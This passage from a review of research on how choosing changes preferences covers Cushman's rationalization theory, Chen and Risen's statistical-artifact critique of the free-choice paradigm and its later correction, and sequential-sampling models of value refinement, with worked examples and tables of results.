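Bem's bread eater infers a preference that he may already have had. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people often rationalize instead, which he defines in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) as inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational. People then often adopt what they invented. This looks like an error. A man who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room gains nothing by deciding that he never wanted cookies.

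Cushman's answer is that much of what people do without reasoning is not a mistake, because it comes from instincts, habits and social norms that evolution, reward and culture have shaped to work fairly well. A baby who pulls back from a ledge by instinct has no belief about ledges. If she then concludes that heights are dangerous, that belief doesn't explain why she pulled back, but it is true and she can use it elsewhere. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. He gives a similar example of women in Fiji who avoid certain seafood while pregnant because custom forbids it. A woman who infers that the seafood is harmful will also know not to feed it to a sick relative. People can also get new goals from their habits. A tennis player who always rushes the net after serving can notice this, work out what it achieves and start planning for it.

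The inference has the form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence. With *a* for the action, *d* for desires and *b* for beliefs, Cushman writes

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*).

The left side is the probability of the desires and beliefs given the action. It is proportional to how likely the action would be if the person had those desires and beliefs, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. The last term makes far-fetched explanations less probable. A woman who jumps away from a snake could explain her jump by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows, but she has good reason to doubt it. People make the same inference about others, and computer scientists use it to work out a goal from observed behavior. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes approximate this calculation, not that people do the arithmetic.

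He agrees with Festinger that dissonance is unpleasant, but compares an explanation that stops there to saying that people eat because they are hungry, which leaves out what hunger is for. The discomfort could be a mechanism whose purpose is learning, in which case both accounts would be right. Against Bem, he argues that people's desires change, and not just their beliefs about those desires. His evidence is that people later choose the same object more often. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a woman who wrongly believed that she liked toasters would also choose them more often.

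### Replies to Cushman

In one of the 26 replies published with Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people rationalize to protect their reputation. They cited findings that people feel less dissonance about private acts than public ones, and that dissonance changes the opinions people state without changing their automatic reactions. In another study they cited, asking people to justify a decision made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and Americans less likely to, as each culture's values would suggest. If rationalizing served to improve decisions, it is hard to see why the audience should matter so much. They also thought that people stick to their excuses because others would hold a sudden change against them. But reputation can't be the only reason people rationalize, since Harmon-Jones's participants came to like an unpleasant drink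 after praising it in a note that they threw away.

Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubted that people rationalize very often. Cushman's examples include an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who tricked people into believing they had unconsciously chosen between two vacation destinations. Participants then rated the "chosen" one higher, but by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Dahl and Waltzer added that most of the Fijian mothers, when interviewed, said the forbidden foods could harm their babies, so they had reasons and were not just following custom. Cushman could answer that the mothers got those reasons by rationalizing the custom, and an interview can't show which came first. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, also thought Cushman had overstated the evidence.

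Others accepted that people rationalize but questioned whether it helps them. Jason D'Cruz described a scientist who ignores sound criticism because she has convinced herself that her colleagues can't grasp her originality. She is protecting a pleasant belief rather than drawing on the wisdom of an instinct, and she may lose her career as a result. D'Cruz suggested separating rationalization that draws on instincts, norms and habits from rationalization that draws on wishful thinking, and he noted that Cushman's claim that rationalization is beneficial on average is an empirical guess. Stuart Brody and Rui Miguel Costa listed studies linking rationalization to shoplifting, child abuse and genocide, but a process can be useful in general even if it also helps criminals.

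Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accepted Cushman's account for instincts and norms but not for habits. When a habit works, they argued, the person already has the belief and desire behind it. When it misfires, as when a parent switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, the person just says "I forgot". Cushman had allowed for something like the second case, predicting that people won't learn from an act they can dismiss as a mistake. For example, a man who jumps away from a rubber snake need not start fearing rubber. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) broadly accepted the idea that rationalization is a useful fiction, but asked how much of it is fictional, and in particular whether Cushman thinks beliefs and desires are real.

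### When an act is good evidence

If people do infer their preferences from their acts, the inference is sound only when the act depended on something they liked or disliked and don't already know about. A man who can't remember why he avoids a restaurant is right to trust the habit, because he probably had a bad meal there. But a woman who weighs everything she knows about two cars and narrowly prefers one learns nothing more from having picked it, so if she treats her choice as another point in the car's favor, she is counting the same evidence twice.

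The $1 students are a harder case. Suppose one of them is unsure how he felt and puts the chance that he enjoyed the tasks at 30%. He assumes that he would certainly have agreed to praise them if he had enjoyed them, and that there was a 40% chance he would have agreed for $1 if he had been bored. By Bayes' rule, his agreement raises the chance that he enjoyed them to 52%. If he had been offered $20, he might put the chance of agreeing while bored at 90%, and his agreement would raise the chance that he enjoyed them to only 32%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Bem described.

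In fact, 23 of the 27 students offered $1 agreed to the request. If 30% of them had enjoyed the tasks and all of those agreed, then about 79% of the bored ones must have agreed too, and agreeing should raise a student's estimate of the chance that he enjoyed the tasks only from 30% to 35%. His reasoning is correct but starts from a false premise, because he notices the money and overlooks how hard it is to turn down an embarrassed experimenter with someone waiting next door. For Sharot's vacationers the premise was entirely false, since they had not made the choice, and any change in their liking based on it was a mistake.

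Small accidents can also grow. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, asked people to choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Participants then became more likely to agree with a view that their candidate later revealed, on abortion for example, whether it came from the left or the right. Preferring a cat owner says almost nothing about one's views on abortion. (People also tend to adopt the opinions of someone they have taken to, which requires no inference from their own vote.)

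Hornsby and Love explain such shifts with a computer model that represents a preference as a point in a space of attributes. The closer an option is to the point, the more likely the model is to choose it. After each choice, the point moves toward the chosen option, and the model gives more weight to whatever attribute set that option apart. They had the model choose 10,000 times between two types of option, comparable to beers that taste alike but have different labels. It started without a preference, so its early choices were more or less random and weren't evidence of one. By chance it chose one type more often, which moved the point toward that type and made the model more likely to choose it again. This continued until the model had a strong preference, which its later choices reflected.

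## The case that much of the change is a statistical artifact

Festinger, Bem and Cushman disagree about why preferences shift after a choice, but all three accept that they do. In 2010 Chen and Risen, an economist at Yale and a psychologist at the University of Chicago, argued that the free-choice paradigm can't establish that preferences shift at all. Nearly everyone's ratings are slightly unreliable, and nearly everyone's choices have something to do with what they like. Under those conditions, a person whose tastes never change will still seem to like the chosen option more and the rejected option less the second time she rates them.

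Critics had objected to the statistics of these experiments since the 1960s, partly because Brehm left out students who chose the article they had rated lower. Chen and Risen thought researchers were making a more basic mistake by treating the choices as if they were randomly assigned, when participants had chosen according to their own tastes.

### Two items that both get a 5

Suppose that a student's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a desk lamp. In a hurry, she rates the toaster a point too low and the lamp a point too high, so both get a 5. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose between them. People usually pick what they like better, so suppose she has an 80% chance of picking the toaster. Then she rates both again. Her second ratings may also be off, but they are as likely to be too high as too low, so they average 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp.

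The table shows what happens with 100 students like her.

| | Students | Average second rating, chosen item | Average second rating, rejected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the toaster | 80 | 6 | 4 |
| Chose the lamp | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The chosen items average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and the rejected items average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. The gap was zero in the first ratings, so the spread is 1.2, even though nobody's liking has changed. For comparison, Brehm's close pairs spread by 0.92 and 0.79 on an eight-point scale.

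The second ratings moved because the first ones were wrong, and they would have moved the same way if the student had never chosen anything. Her choice matters only because the experimenter can use it to predict which item is likely to rise. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which item to label "chosen", the second ratings would average 5 under both labels, with no spread.

Leaving out participants who choose against their first ratings, as Brehm did, doesn't remove the bias. About a quarter of participants in free-choice experiments choose the item they rated lower. Many of them probably liked it better all along, so their second ratings would tend to reverse the first ones. If they are dropped from the group that chooses but not from a comparison group that never chooses, the first group ends up with a larger share of people whose first ratings were right.

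### Monkeys, children and a third option

The same problem affects experiments that measure later choices instead of ratings. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom reported choice-induced preference change in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, using stickers for the children and M&M's for the monkeys. They started with three items, A, B and C, that the child seemed to like equally. The child chose between A and B, then between the rejected item and C. If rejecting B had made the child like it less, she should now prefer C. Children who had rejected B picked it over C only 37% of the time. Children in a control group, who received A without choosing it, picked B 53% of the time.

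Egan and her colleagues compared the 37% with 50%, the rate they expected from children who still liked B and C equally. Chen and Risen objected that 50% is the wrong benchmark. Few children like three stickers exactly equally, and a child with any preferences could rank them in six ways, from best to worst: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Before the child chooses, all six are equally likely, and C ranks above B in three of them. Once she has picked A over B, only ABC, ACB and CAB fit her choice, and C ranks above B in two of those three. A child whose tastes never change should therefore pick B 33% of the time, close to the 37% that the experiment found.

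Chen and Risen compare the mistake to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it. Contestants who treat his choice of door as random get the odds wrong. Egan and her colleagues treated the child's first choice as random in much the same way.

But the figure of one in three is an extreme, because it assumes that children always take the sticker they like better. The psychologists Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski, who debated this point with Chen and Risen in 2009, stressed that choices are unreliable too. If children pick the better-liked sticker 80% of the time, choosing A over B raises the chance that C is truly better than B to only 60%, and they will pick C 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. To get the observed 63% from fixed tastes alone, they would have to pick the sticker they like better about 94% of the time, which seems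 high for stickers they had just rated as equal. So the artifact could explain all of the result or only part of it, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Egan and her colleagues later ran new versions in which the first choice could not reflect what the children or monkeys liked.

### Choosing after the second rating

To measure the artifact, an experimenter needs a group that shows the artifact and nothing else. Chen and Risen got one by changing the order of the tasks. Participants in the standard order rate, choose and rate again, while those in the control order rate twice and then choose. The experimenter uses the control group's late choice to label one item chosen and the other rejected, then calculates the spread between the two ratings as usual. Since these participants had not yet chosen when they gave their second ratings, the choice can't have changed the ratings, and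 any spread comes from what the choice reveals about preferences they already had.

Suppose the spread is 1.6 in the standard order and 1.2 in the control order, where it is measured before people choose. Choosing then accounts for 0.4 of the spread. A researcher who compared the 1.6 with zero, as most had done, would attribute all of it to choosing.

Chen and Risen tried this with 80 students at the University of Chicago, who twice ranked 15 postcard-sized prints by artists such as Monet, Van Gogh and Kandinsky. The students also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half made it afterwards. To disguise it, the experimenters mixed it with choices between new prints. With rankings, the spread is the number of places the chosen print rises plus the number of places the rejected print falls.

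| | Spread, standard order | Spread, control order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (40 students per group) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second experiment (50 students per group) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, the prints moved 1.75 places apart in the control group before anyone had chosen between them, far more than chance would explain. The difference of 0.45 between the groups could easily be due to chance.

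Chen and Risen then analyzed the same data using Brehm's method. They dropped the 12 students in the standard order who had chosen their 9th-ranked print and compared the remaining 28 with the whole control group. Among the 28, the 7th-ranked print gained 1.36 places on the 9th, whereas in the control group it lost 0.10 places. By the usual rules, this statistically significant difference (p = 0.046) would have counted as evidence of dissonance. With the 12 students included, the 7th-ranked print lost 0.30 places to the 9th in the standard order.

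A defender of dissonance theory could say that the choice in this experiment hardly mattered. Each student made 12 choices and expected only one of the chosen prints as a poster, so the chance of getting any particular one was about 8%. In the second experiment, 100 new students made the critical choice knowing they would get the print they picked. The standard group now showed about twice as much spread as the control group, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06).

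The effect of choosing was about 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3 to 0.6) and 0.38 in the second (just below zero to almost 0.8). Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the artifact exists, since it produced about 80% of the spread in the first and half of it in the second. But they are too small to show whether choosing adds anything.

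Control students who went on to choose their 9th-ranked print had already moved it up in the second ranking, past the print they had first put above it. Ranking may itself be a sort of choice that people justify to reduce dissonance, but these students did the opposite of justifying their first ranking. They also couldn't have been preparing for a difficult choice, because they didn't know which two prints the experimenters would offer them.

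### What the control assumes

Subtracting the control group's spread from the standard group's is valid only if choices reveal as much about preferences in both orders. Participants in the control group look at the items one more time before they choose. If this makes them choose more carefully, their spread will overstate the artifact and hide part of a real effect. If it bores them and they choose carelessly, their spread will understate the artifact. In these experiments, the two groups went against their first ranking at similar rates, 30% in the standard group and 28% in the control group in the first experiment, and 22% and 24% in the second.

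Subtracting the control group's artifact would tend to remove too much if tastes drift during the session for reasons unrelated to choosing. In the control order, the choice comes last and reflects all the drift between the two ratings, whereas in the standard order it comes between them and reflects only the drift up to that point. The artifact would therefore tend to be larger in the control group. Drift would not make the older experiments valid, because a change of mind that happens before a choice is not an effect of the choice.

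Chen and Risen thought they could show that unstable tastes were not the only reason people's rankings changed. If every ranking perfectly captured a person's taste at the time, they argued, the first ranking would not help predict the final choice once the second was known, and they reported that it did help. Their own counts don't support this. In the control group of the first experiment, 31 students put the two prints in the same order both times, and 28 of them (90%) chose the higher one. The other nine reversed the order the second time, and eight of them (89%) chose the print they now ranked higher. If the first ranking had added information, these nine should have followed their second ranking less often than the others did. With only nine such students, the data can't rule out either noise in the rankings or drift in tastes.

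### How noise changes the artifact

Izuma and Murayama simulated 10,000 free-choice experiments, each with ten participants who rated 80 items on a ten-point scale. They set each participant's true liking for every item and kept it fixed. Each rating was the true liking plus random noise, rounded to a whole number. The program paired items with the same first rating, and participants usually chose the one with the higher true liking. On average, the chosen items got higher second ratings than the rejected ones, even though the participants' true likings had not changed.

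The details also matched what dissonance theory would predict, although the simulated participants had no need to justify their choices. Most of the spread came from lower ratings of the rejected item when both items were attractive, and from higher ratings of the chosen item when both were unattractive. Dissonance theory would explain this pattern by people's need to justify giving up something good or accepting something bad. The simulation produced it because extreme first ratings are often partly due to luck. Both items in an attractive pair therefore tend to fall, with the one the participant likes less falling further, while both items in an unattractive pair tend to rise, with the one the participant likes more rising further.

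When the two items were more than two points apart in the first ratings, Izuma and Murayama found no noticeable spread. Nearly everyone chose the item they had rated higher, so the choice added little information. Festinger had also expected less change after easy choices, so Brehm's finding that close pairs spread apart more than distant ones does not favor dissonance theory over the artifact explanation.

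The size of the artifact depends on how much noise there is and where it enters. Noise in the choice always shrinks the artifact. In the toaster example, the spread is 1.2 if students pick the better item 80% of the time, 0.4 if they pick it 60% of the time, and zero if they choose by tossing a coin.

As the ratings get noisier, the simulated spread first grows and then shrinks. If ratings were perfect, two items that both got a 5 would be equally well liked, and choosing between them would reveal nothing about which the person preferred. With a little noise, items the person likes unequally can get the same rating, which creates the artifact. Izuma and Murayama say the spread shrinks at high noise levels because errors in the second ratings hide the difference between the items. That probably depends on the scale having ends. Errors that average to zero don't change the average gap, but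 on a ten-point scale very noisy ratings pile up at 1 and 10 whatever the person likes.

A difference in noise between groups can therefore be mistaken for a psychological effect. Suppose a researcher has some participants choose while memorizing a long number, finds less spreading among them, and concludes that reducing dissonance takes mental effort. The distracted participants may have chosen more carelessly, which would have reduced the artifact. Izuma and Murayama think many comparisons between randomly assigned groups may still be valid, but only if the treatment did not affect how noisy the ratings or choices were.

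The problem is worse for individual scores. Using data from an earlier brain-imaging experiment that included the control order, Izuma and Murayama estimated that the ordinary spread explained only about 28% of the variation between people in how much their preferences had really changed. A researcher who correlates the spread with a personality trait is therefore mostly correlating the trait with something other than preference change.

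### Older findings that need a control

In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that patients with amnesia, like people with normal memory, ranked art prints higher after choosing them and lower after rejecting them. If this is dissonance reduction, it doesn't depend on people deliberately justifying a choice they remember. Chen and Risen pointed out that the students in their control condition had no choice to remember either, because they did both rankings before choosing, and the gap between the items they later chose and those they later rejected also widened.

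Lieberman's group had anticipated part of the problem and compared the prints people chose between with a second set that people only ranked. But the group had to guess which prints each person would have chosen from the second set, and assumed that someone who went against his ranking in one set would have done so in the other. Chen and Risen replied that going against a ranking is some evidence of how a person feels about two particular prints, but little evidence of how he would treat another pair.

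The artifact explains differences between cultures less easily. Several studies found less spreading in Japanese than in North American participants, and Chen and Risen conceded that nothing in their argument obviously implies this. They suggested a possible explanation, based on a 2008 study in which Indian participants' choices followed their personal preferences less closely than North Americans' choices did. If this is also true in Japan, perhaps because people there take others' wishes into account, choices there would reveal less about personal taste and the artifact would be smaller. This explanation is speculative, but a control group could test it.

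Brain measurements have the same problem as ratings. Tali Sharot and colleagues found in 2009 that activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that responds to reward, differed more between chosen and rejected options after the choice than before it. But brain activity is also an imperfect sign of what someone likes, so sorting it by the person's choice can make this difference appear to grow even if their preferences haven't changed.

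Experiments in which everyone does the same thing avoid this artifact. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people who had gone through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had gone through a mild one. If a quarter of those facing the severe initiation had walked out, the ones who stayed would have been the keenest from the start, and that could have explained their greater liking. Only one person refused. Induced compliance experiments also need everyone to do the same thing. According to Chen and Risen, experimenters have to convince participants that they are free to refuse while making sure that all of them agree. Festinger and Carlsmith came close to full agreement, but a few of their students did not go through with the lie.

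### The theorem and its mistake

Chen and Risen claimed that the artifact must occur whenever three assumptions hold, and offered a mathematical proof. With *u* for true liking and *r* for a rating, they assumed that:

1. Ratings are unbiased. For an item with a true liking of *u*, the average of *r* is *u*.
2. Choices follow liking more often than not. If *u* is higher for one item than for another, the chance of choosing that item is above 1/2.
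3. Ratings follow liking more often than not, but imperfectly. If *u* is higher for one item than for another, the chance that *r* is higher too is above 1/2 and below 1.

Their theorem states that if tastes are stable and these assumptions hold, the free-choice paradigm will on average produce a positive spread.

The proof takes two items, the first of which people initially rated D points higher. Chen and Risen reasoned that because tastes are stable, the gap in the second ratings should also average D. People who choose the first item presumably like it more, relative to the other, than people who choose the other item do. The gap in their second ratings should therefore average more than D, and the gap among everyone else less than D. For people who choose the first item, the spread is the later gap minus D. The rest choose the item they initially rated lower, so their spread is D minus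 the later gap. Both groups should therefore show a positive spread on average.

The mathematical economists Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the gap between the second ratings need not average D. Researchers pick a pair because its first ratings were D points apart, and some of that distance is usually error. In one of their examples, the first item is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a person, the second is worth 2, 3 or 4, and any rating can be off by at most a point. The first ratings can be five points apart only if they are 0 and 5. The true values must then be 1 and 4, so the second ratings will be 3 points apart on average.

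This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. Chen and Risen treated it as negligible in their main proof, because experimenters usually pick middling items with similar ratings. They also added a longer proof that allows for it by comparing people who choose with people who rate the items twice and never choose.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that this version fails as well. In the same example, suppose that a rating is a point too high 20% of the time and a point too low another 20%. Among people who first rated the two items equally, the gap grows more for those who never choose than for those who do, if the choosers pick the worse item more than about 21% of the time. This happens because the item that people generally like better tends to move ahead in the second ratings whether anyone chooses or not, and careless choosers often pick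 the other item, so the better-liked one is labeled as rejected.

A short formula shows when the artifact is positive. Let *g* be a person's true gap between two items and D the gap in her first ratings, both measured as the item she rated higher minus the other one, and let *p* be the chance that she chooses the item she rated higher. Assume that her errors in rating and choosing are unrelated. If she chooses the higher-rated item, her spread averages *g* − D. If she chooses the other one, it averages D − *g*. Her expected spread is therefore

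*p*(*g* − D) + (1 − *p*)(D − *g*) = (2*p* − 1)(*g* − D).

For the student with the toaster and the lamp, D is 0, *g* is 2 and *p* is 0.8, so the spread is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, as before. But if someone really prefers the item she rated higher, and her first ratings exaggerated the difference, then *p* is above 1/2 and *g* is below D. The spread is then negative, because the first bracket is positive and the second is negative.

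Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a counterexample to the theorem. They keep the two items and the 20% rating errors, assume people choose the better item 90% of the time, and consider only those who first rated the second item two points above the first. About 96% of these people like the second item better, and the rest like the two equally. But the true gap averages only about 1.67 points, so the ratings tend to move closer together the second time, with an expected spread of −0.2. Tastes are fixed and all three assumptions hold, so the theorem is false as stated.

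They also ran 60,000 simulated experiments, each with 40 participants rating 80 options from 1 to 19. The average spread was positive for pairs with nearly equal first ratings and negative for pairs two or more points apart. How close the ratings must be for the average spread to be positive depends on the scale, since two points is a small difference on a 19-point scale but a large one on a five-point scale.

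When the first ratings are exactly equal, however, Chen and Risen were right. With D at zero, the formula becomes (2*p* − 1)*g*. If the person truly prefers one of the items, she is more likely to choose it, so the two factors have the same sign and their product is positive whichever item she prefers. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved this for any model that satisfies the first two assumptions, even if it violates the third, provided that errors in ratings and choices are independent and that equal ratings do not always mean equal liking.

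### What the correction leaves standing

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the free-choice paradigm is flawed and that researchers should replace it. A sound test should show no change in people whose tastes are fixed, but this one can show a change in either direction. They disagree with Chen and Risen about how to interpret the older studies. They argue that if those studies had measured only an artifact that can be positive or negative, some should have shown negative spreading, yet for decades researchers reported positive spreading. They conclude that choosing probably changes preferences, but that the flaw has often made the effect look larger than it is.

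The argument has two weak points, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi mention the facts behind both. First, researchers may not have published studies that found negative spreading or none. Second, they usually test dissonance theory with pairs of items rated nearly equally, because they expect those pairs to produce the most dissonance. For such pairs the artifact is positive, as it was in both of Chen and Risen's control groups, whose prints were two places apart in a ranking of 15. So even if tastes were fixed, decades of studies using close pairs would have produced roughly the positive results they did.

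Pairs with clearly different first ratings should be more informative, since fixed tastes would usually produce little or negative spreading there. Brehm's distant pairs spread by 0.62 in one group and 0.11 in the other. But these figures already add back the narrowing he expected from chance. He also dropped the students who chose against their ratings, which pushes the spread up. Without those students' second ratings, nobody can say how much of the 0.62 would remain.

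## The case that preferences are worked out while choosing

Chen and Risen treated errors in people's first ratings as a measurement flaw that can make fixed tastes seem to change. Some decision researchers think these errors are why tastes change. They argue that when someone rates a snack in a few seconds, she gives a rough estimate based on whatever comes to mind. If she later has to choose between two snacks with similar ratings, she can't decide from those estimates, so she thinks harder and improves them. On this account, called value refinement, her estimates move apart as part of reaching a decision, and she has no discomfort to relieve afterwards.

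Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange very highly, mainly for their taste. She can't choose between them on taste, so she also considers which is healthier and takes the orange. When she rates them again, she still gives health more weight than she did at first, and she rates the orange higher. The traditional view in neuroscience, as Voigt (2022) describes it in *Where do our preferences come from?*, is that stable preferences come before choices and change only when someone learns something new from outside, as a shopper does by tasting what she bought.

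Thinking takes effort, so people would not refine their estimate of every option's value. Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau proposed that people weigh the effort against how much more confident it would make them. An easy choice needs little thought, so it should hardly change the ratings. Ratings should change more when the options are close or the person is unsure about them.

### How evidence adds up to a choice

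Sequential sampling models describe a decision as a running tally of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, a widely used version, the tally starts at zero. At each moment the person gets a noisy impression of how much better one option is than the other and adds it to the tally. Impressions that favor the first option push the tally up, and impressions that favor the second push it down. Once the tally is far enough from zero in either direction, she stops and picks that option. With E for the tally, μ₁ and μ₂ for the values of the options, and δ for how efficiently she turns value into evidence, each step is

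new E = old E + δ(μ₁ − μ₂) + noise.

If the values are far apart, the tally moves steadily in one direction, so she chooses quickly and predictably. If they are close, the noise affects the tally more, so her choice is slower and harder to predict. Real choices follow the same pattern. But the values in the standard model stay fixed, so it cannot represent a change in liking.

Lee and Pezzulo got around this by treating the final tally as a new estimate. If deliberation lasts for a time T, the average gap in value implied by all the impressions is

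inferred gap = E / (δT).

As usual, the spread is the later gap minus the gap in the first ratings. To use invented numbers, suppose a person rates an orange 0.10 above a chocolate bar on a scale from 0 to 1, δ is 2 per second, and she decides when the tally reaches 1. If she picks the orange after 2 seconds, the inferred gap is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25, and the spread is 0.15. If she picks it after 10 seconds, the inferred gap is 0.05, and the spread is −0.05. If she picks the chocolate after 2 seconds, the chocolate has gone from 0.10 behind to 0.25 ahead, so the spread is 0.35.

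### How well the model fits

Lee and Pezzulo used data from two earlier studies, in which 457 people rated snacks for overall value, pleasure and nutrition, chose between pairs, and then rated the snacks again. They compared three versions of the model. The first uses only the overall ratings. The second gathers evidence on pleasure and nutrition separately and adds the two together. The third does the same but also lets one attribute start to count later than the other. They fitted each version to each person's choices and response times, but not to the changes in ratings, and then simulated the same choices. In the table, a choice is hard if the two snacks' first ratings differed by less than the median of 0.21.

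| | Participants | Basic model | Two attributes | Two attributes, one delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated snack, hard choices | 76% | 66% | 56% | 56% |
| Chose the higher-rated snack, easy choices | 93% | 96% | 84% | 84% |
| Spread, hard choices | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Spread, easy choices | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

All three versions reproduce the larger spread after hard choices, but they make it about three to four times too large. In hard choices, the versions with two attributes also pick the higher-rated snack only slightly more often than chance. Lee and Pezzulo claim only that the versions match the general patterns, and they did not formally test which version fits best.

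Some of these patterns are weak evidence for refinement. Both the participants and the simulations showed more spread when choices were faster. But the simulated tally always ends near the same threshold, so dividing it by a shorter time must give a larger gap. The effect of difficulty doesn't favor refinement either. In the basic model the values never change, and all the spread comes from noise in the tally.

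Attribute disparity provides a better test. It is high when one snack is much tastier and the other much healthier. Participants' ratings spread more for such pairs, even when the gap in overall value was the same. The basic model has no information about attributes, so it did not reproduce this effect, but the other two versions did.

The models don't include confidence in the choice or certainty about the ratings. Lee and Pezzulo rely on earlier studies for these, in which spread was larger when people were less certain of their ratings beforehand and more confident in their choice afterwards. Their conclusion that the model removes the need for dissonance theory goes too far, because they showed only that deliberation could produce the spread. They also had no model of how people rate a single snack, so they had to assume that later ratings resemble the estimate at the moment of choice.

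### Attributes that shift together

Lee and Holyoak (2021) introduced disparity in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* and illustrated it with two choices between options that each have two attributes. In both choices, the options are worth 60 and 50 if the attributes count equally. The last column adds what happens if the person comes to give the first attribute 60% of the weight.

| | Option A | Option B | Gap, equal weights | Gap, 60% on the first attribute |
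|---|---|---|---|---|
| High disparity | 90 and 30 | 20 and 80 | 10 | 22 |
| Low disparity | 65 and 55 | 45 and 55 | 10 | 12 |

The same small shift in weight more than doubles the gap in the first choice but barely changes it in the second. An equal shift toward the second attribute would put option B slightly ahead in the first choice. Lee and Holyoak suggested that attention matters too, because people notice an attribute more when one option is far ahead on it.

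In their experiments, ratings of pleasure and nutrition also moved in favor of the chosen snack. This is a coherence shift, in which a person's judgments of the separate attributes come to agree with the decision they are forming. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) had found the same shift in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, where participants chose between two job offers. While deciding, participants came to rate the attributes of the offer they would choose more favorably and those of the other offer less favorably.

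The usual explanation is constraint satisfaction, in which judgments that support each other grow stronger and conflicting ones grow weaker until they are consistent overall. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, present this as a revival of social psychology's older consistency theories, which include Festinger's. The two sides therefore agree that people seek consistency and disagree mainly about when and why.

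Coherence and refinement are not quite the same, although researchers often treat them together. A person who refines her estimates should sometimes discover that she prefers the option she had rated lower. If she instead shifts her judgments to favor whichever option is ahead, the decision will be easier but may be worse. For example, if she convinces herself that a job with a long commute has a short one, her judgments become more coherent but less accurate.

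Lee and Holyoak also gave people tasks other than choosing. Some compared the value of two snacks, some judged how similar they were in general, and others did tasks that required no comparison and didn't mention value. The ratings changed in the same general way. Refinement theorists expect these changes because they attribute them to actively considering the options. Festinger's theory doesn't predict them, since nobody had committed to anything. But the selection artifact also appears without an earlier choice, so these tasks don't rule it out.

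### A third option

Lee (2025), in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, had people choose among three snacks at a time and analyzed data from 46 participants. He measured spread as the change in the chosen snack's rating minus the average change in the other two. Spread fell from 8% of the scale to 5% and then 3% as the gap between the two highest-rated snacks grew. On average, the chosen snack's rating rose by 4%, the better rejected snack's fell by 4%, and the worst snack's did not change.

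Refinement fits this if people spend most of their effort on the serious contenders. Lee argues that people considered the worst snack too, because its rating rose slightly more when the best snack had a higher initial rating. Refining an estimate would not obviously have that effect. He suggests that when one option clearly dominates, the ratings of the others may move toward its rating instead of away from it.

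Participants also marked how unsure they were about each rating. Spread was larger when they had been less certain, and their certainty rose between the first and second ratings, as we would expect if people refine their estimates while choosing. But people who were more certain did not choose the higher-rated snack more often, which is odd if certainty means having a better estimate. Lee did not include a group that chose only after rating twice, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the spread is an artifact.

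### Preferences that carry over between choices

Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) did not use second ratings in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. Each snack appeared seven times. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to repeat their choice if the two choices were close together, so their preferences seem to have changed during the session.

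To measure how much preferences shifted, Zylberberg and colleagues started with each person's stated prices. After every choice, they raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The amount that best explained people's choices averaged $0.18. The adjusted values also predicted response times better than the stated prices did, even though the researchers had not used response times to calculate them.

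If tastes were fixed and the stated prices merely inaccurate, these adjustments should work equally well from the first choice to the last or from the last to the first. They worked better in the true order in this dataset and a second one, but not in a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Even in reverse, the adjustments worked better than the stated prices, and Zylberberg and colleagues concede that inaccurate prices may be part of the reason.

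Zylberberg and colleagues explain the changes in value by a person's state of mind. Someone who sees French fries may realize that she craves salt, and the craving may last for several choices. They built this into a drift-diffusion model by making each impression of a snack resemble the previous impression of that snack, even when several choices came between them. The model reproduced the main findings, including the advantage of the true order. In this model, values change during deliberation, and the choice reflects them at that moment without changing them. Tastes that changed over time for other reasons, such as growing hunger, would probably produce much the same pattern. The researchers say they can't determine whether the change happens during the decision or after it.

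### During the decision or after it

In Festinger's version of the theory, dissonance begins with commitment, so ratings of the options should not move apart until the person has chosen. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon's studies of legal decisions provided some of the evidence against this. According to Simon et al. (2004), people's evaluations shifted mostly before they openly committed to a decision, though some of the shift came afterward.

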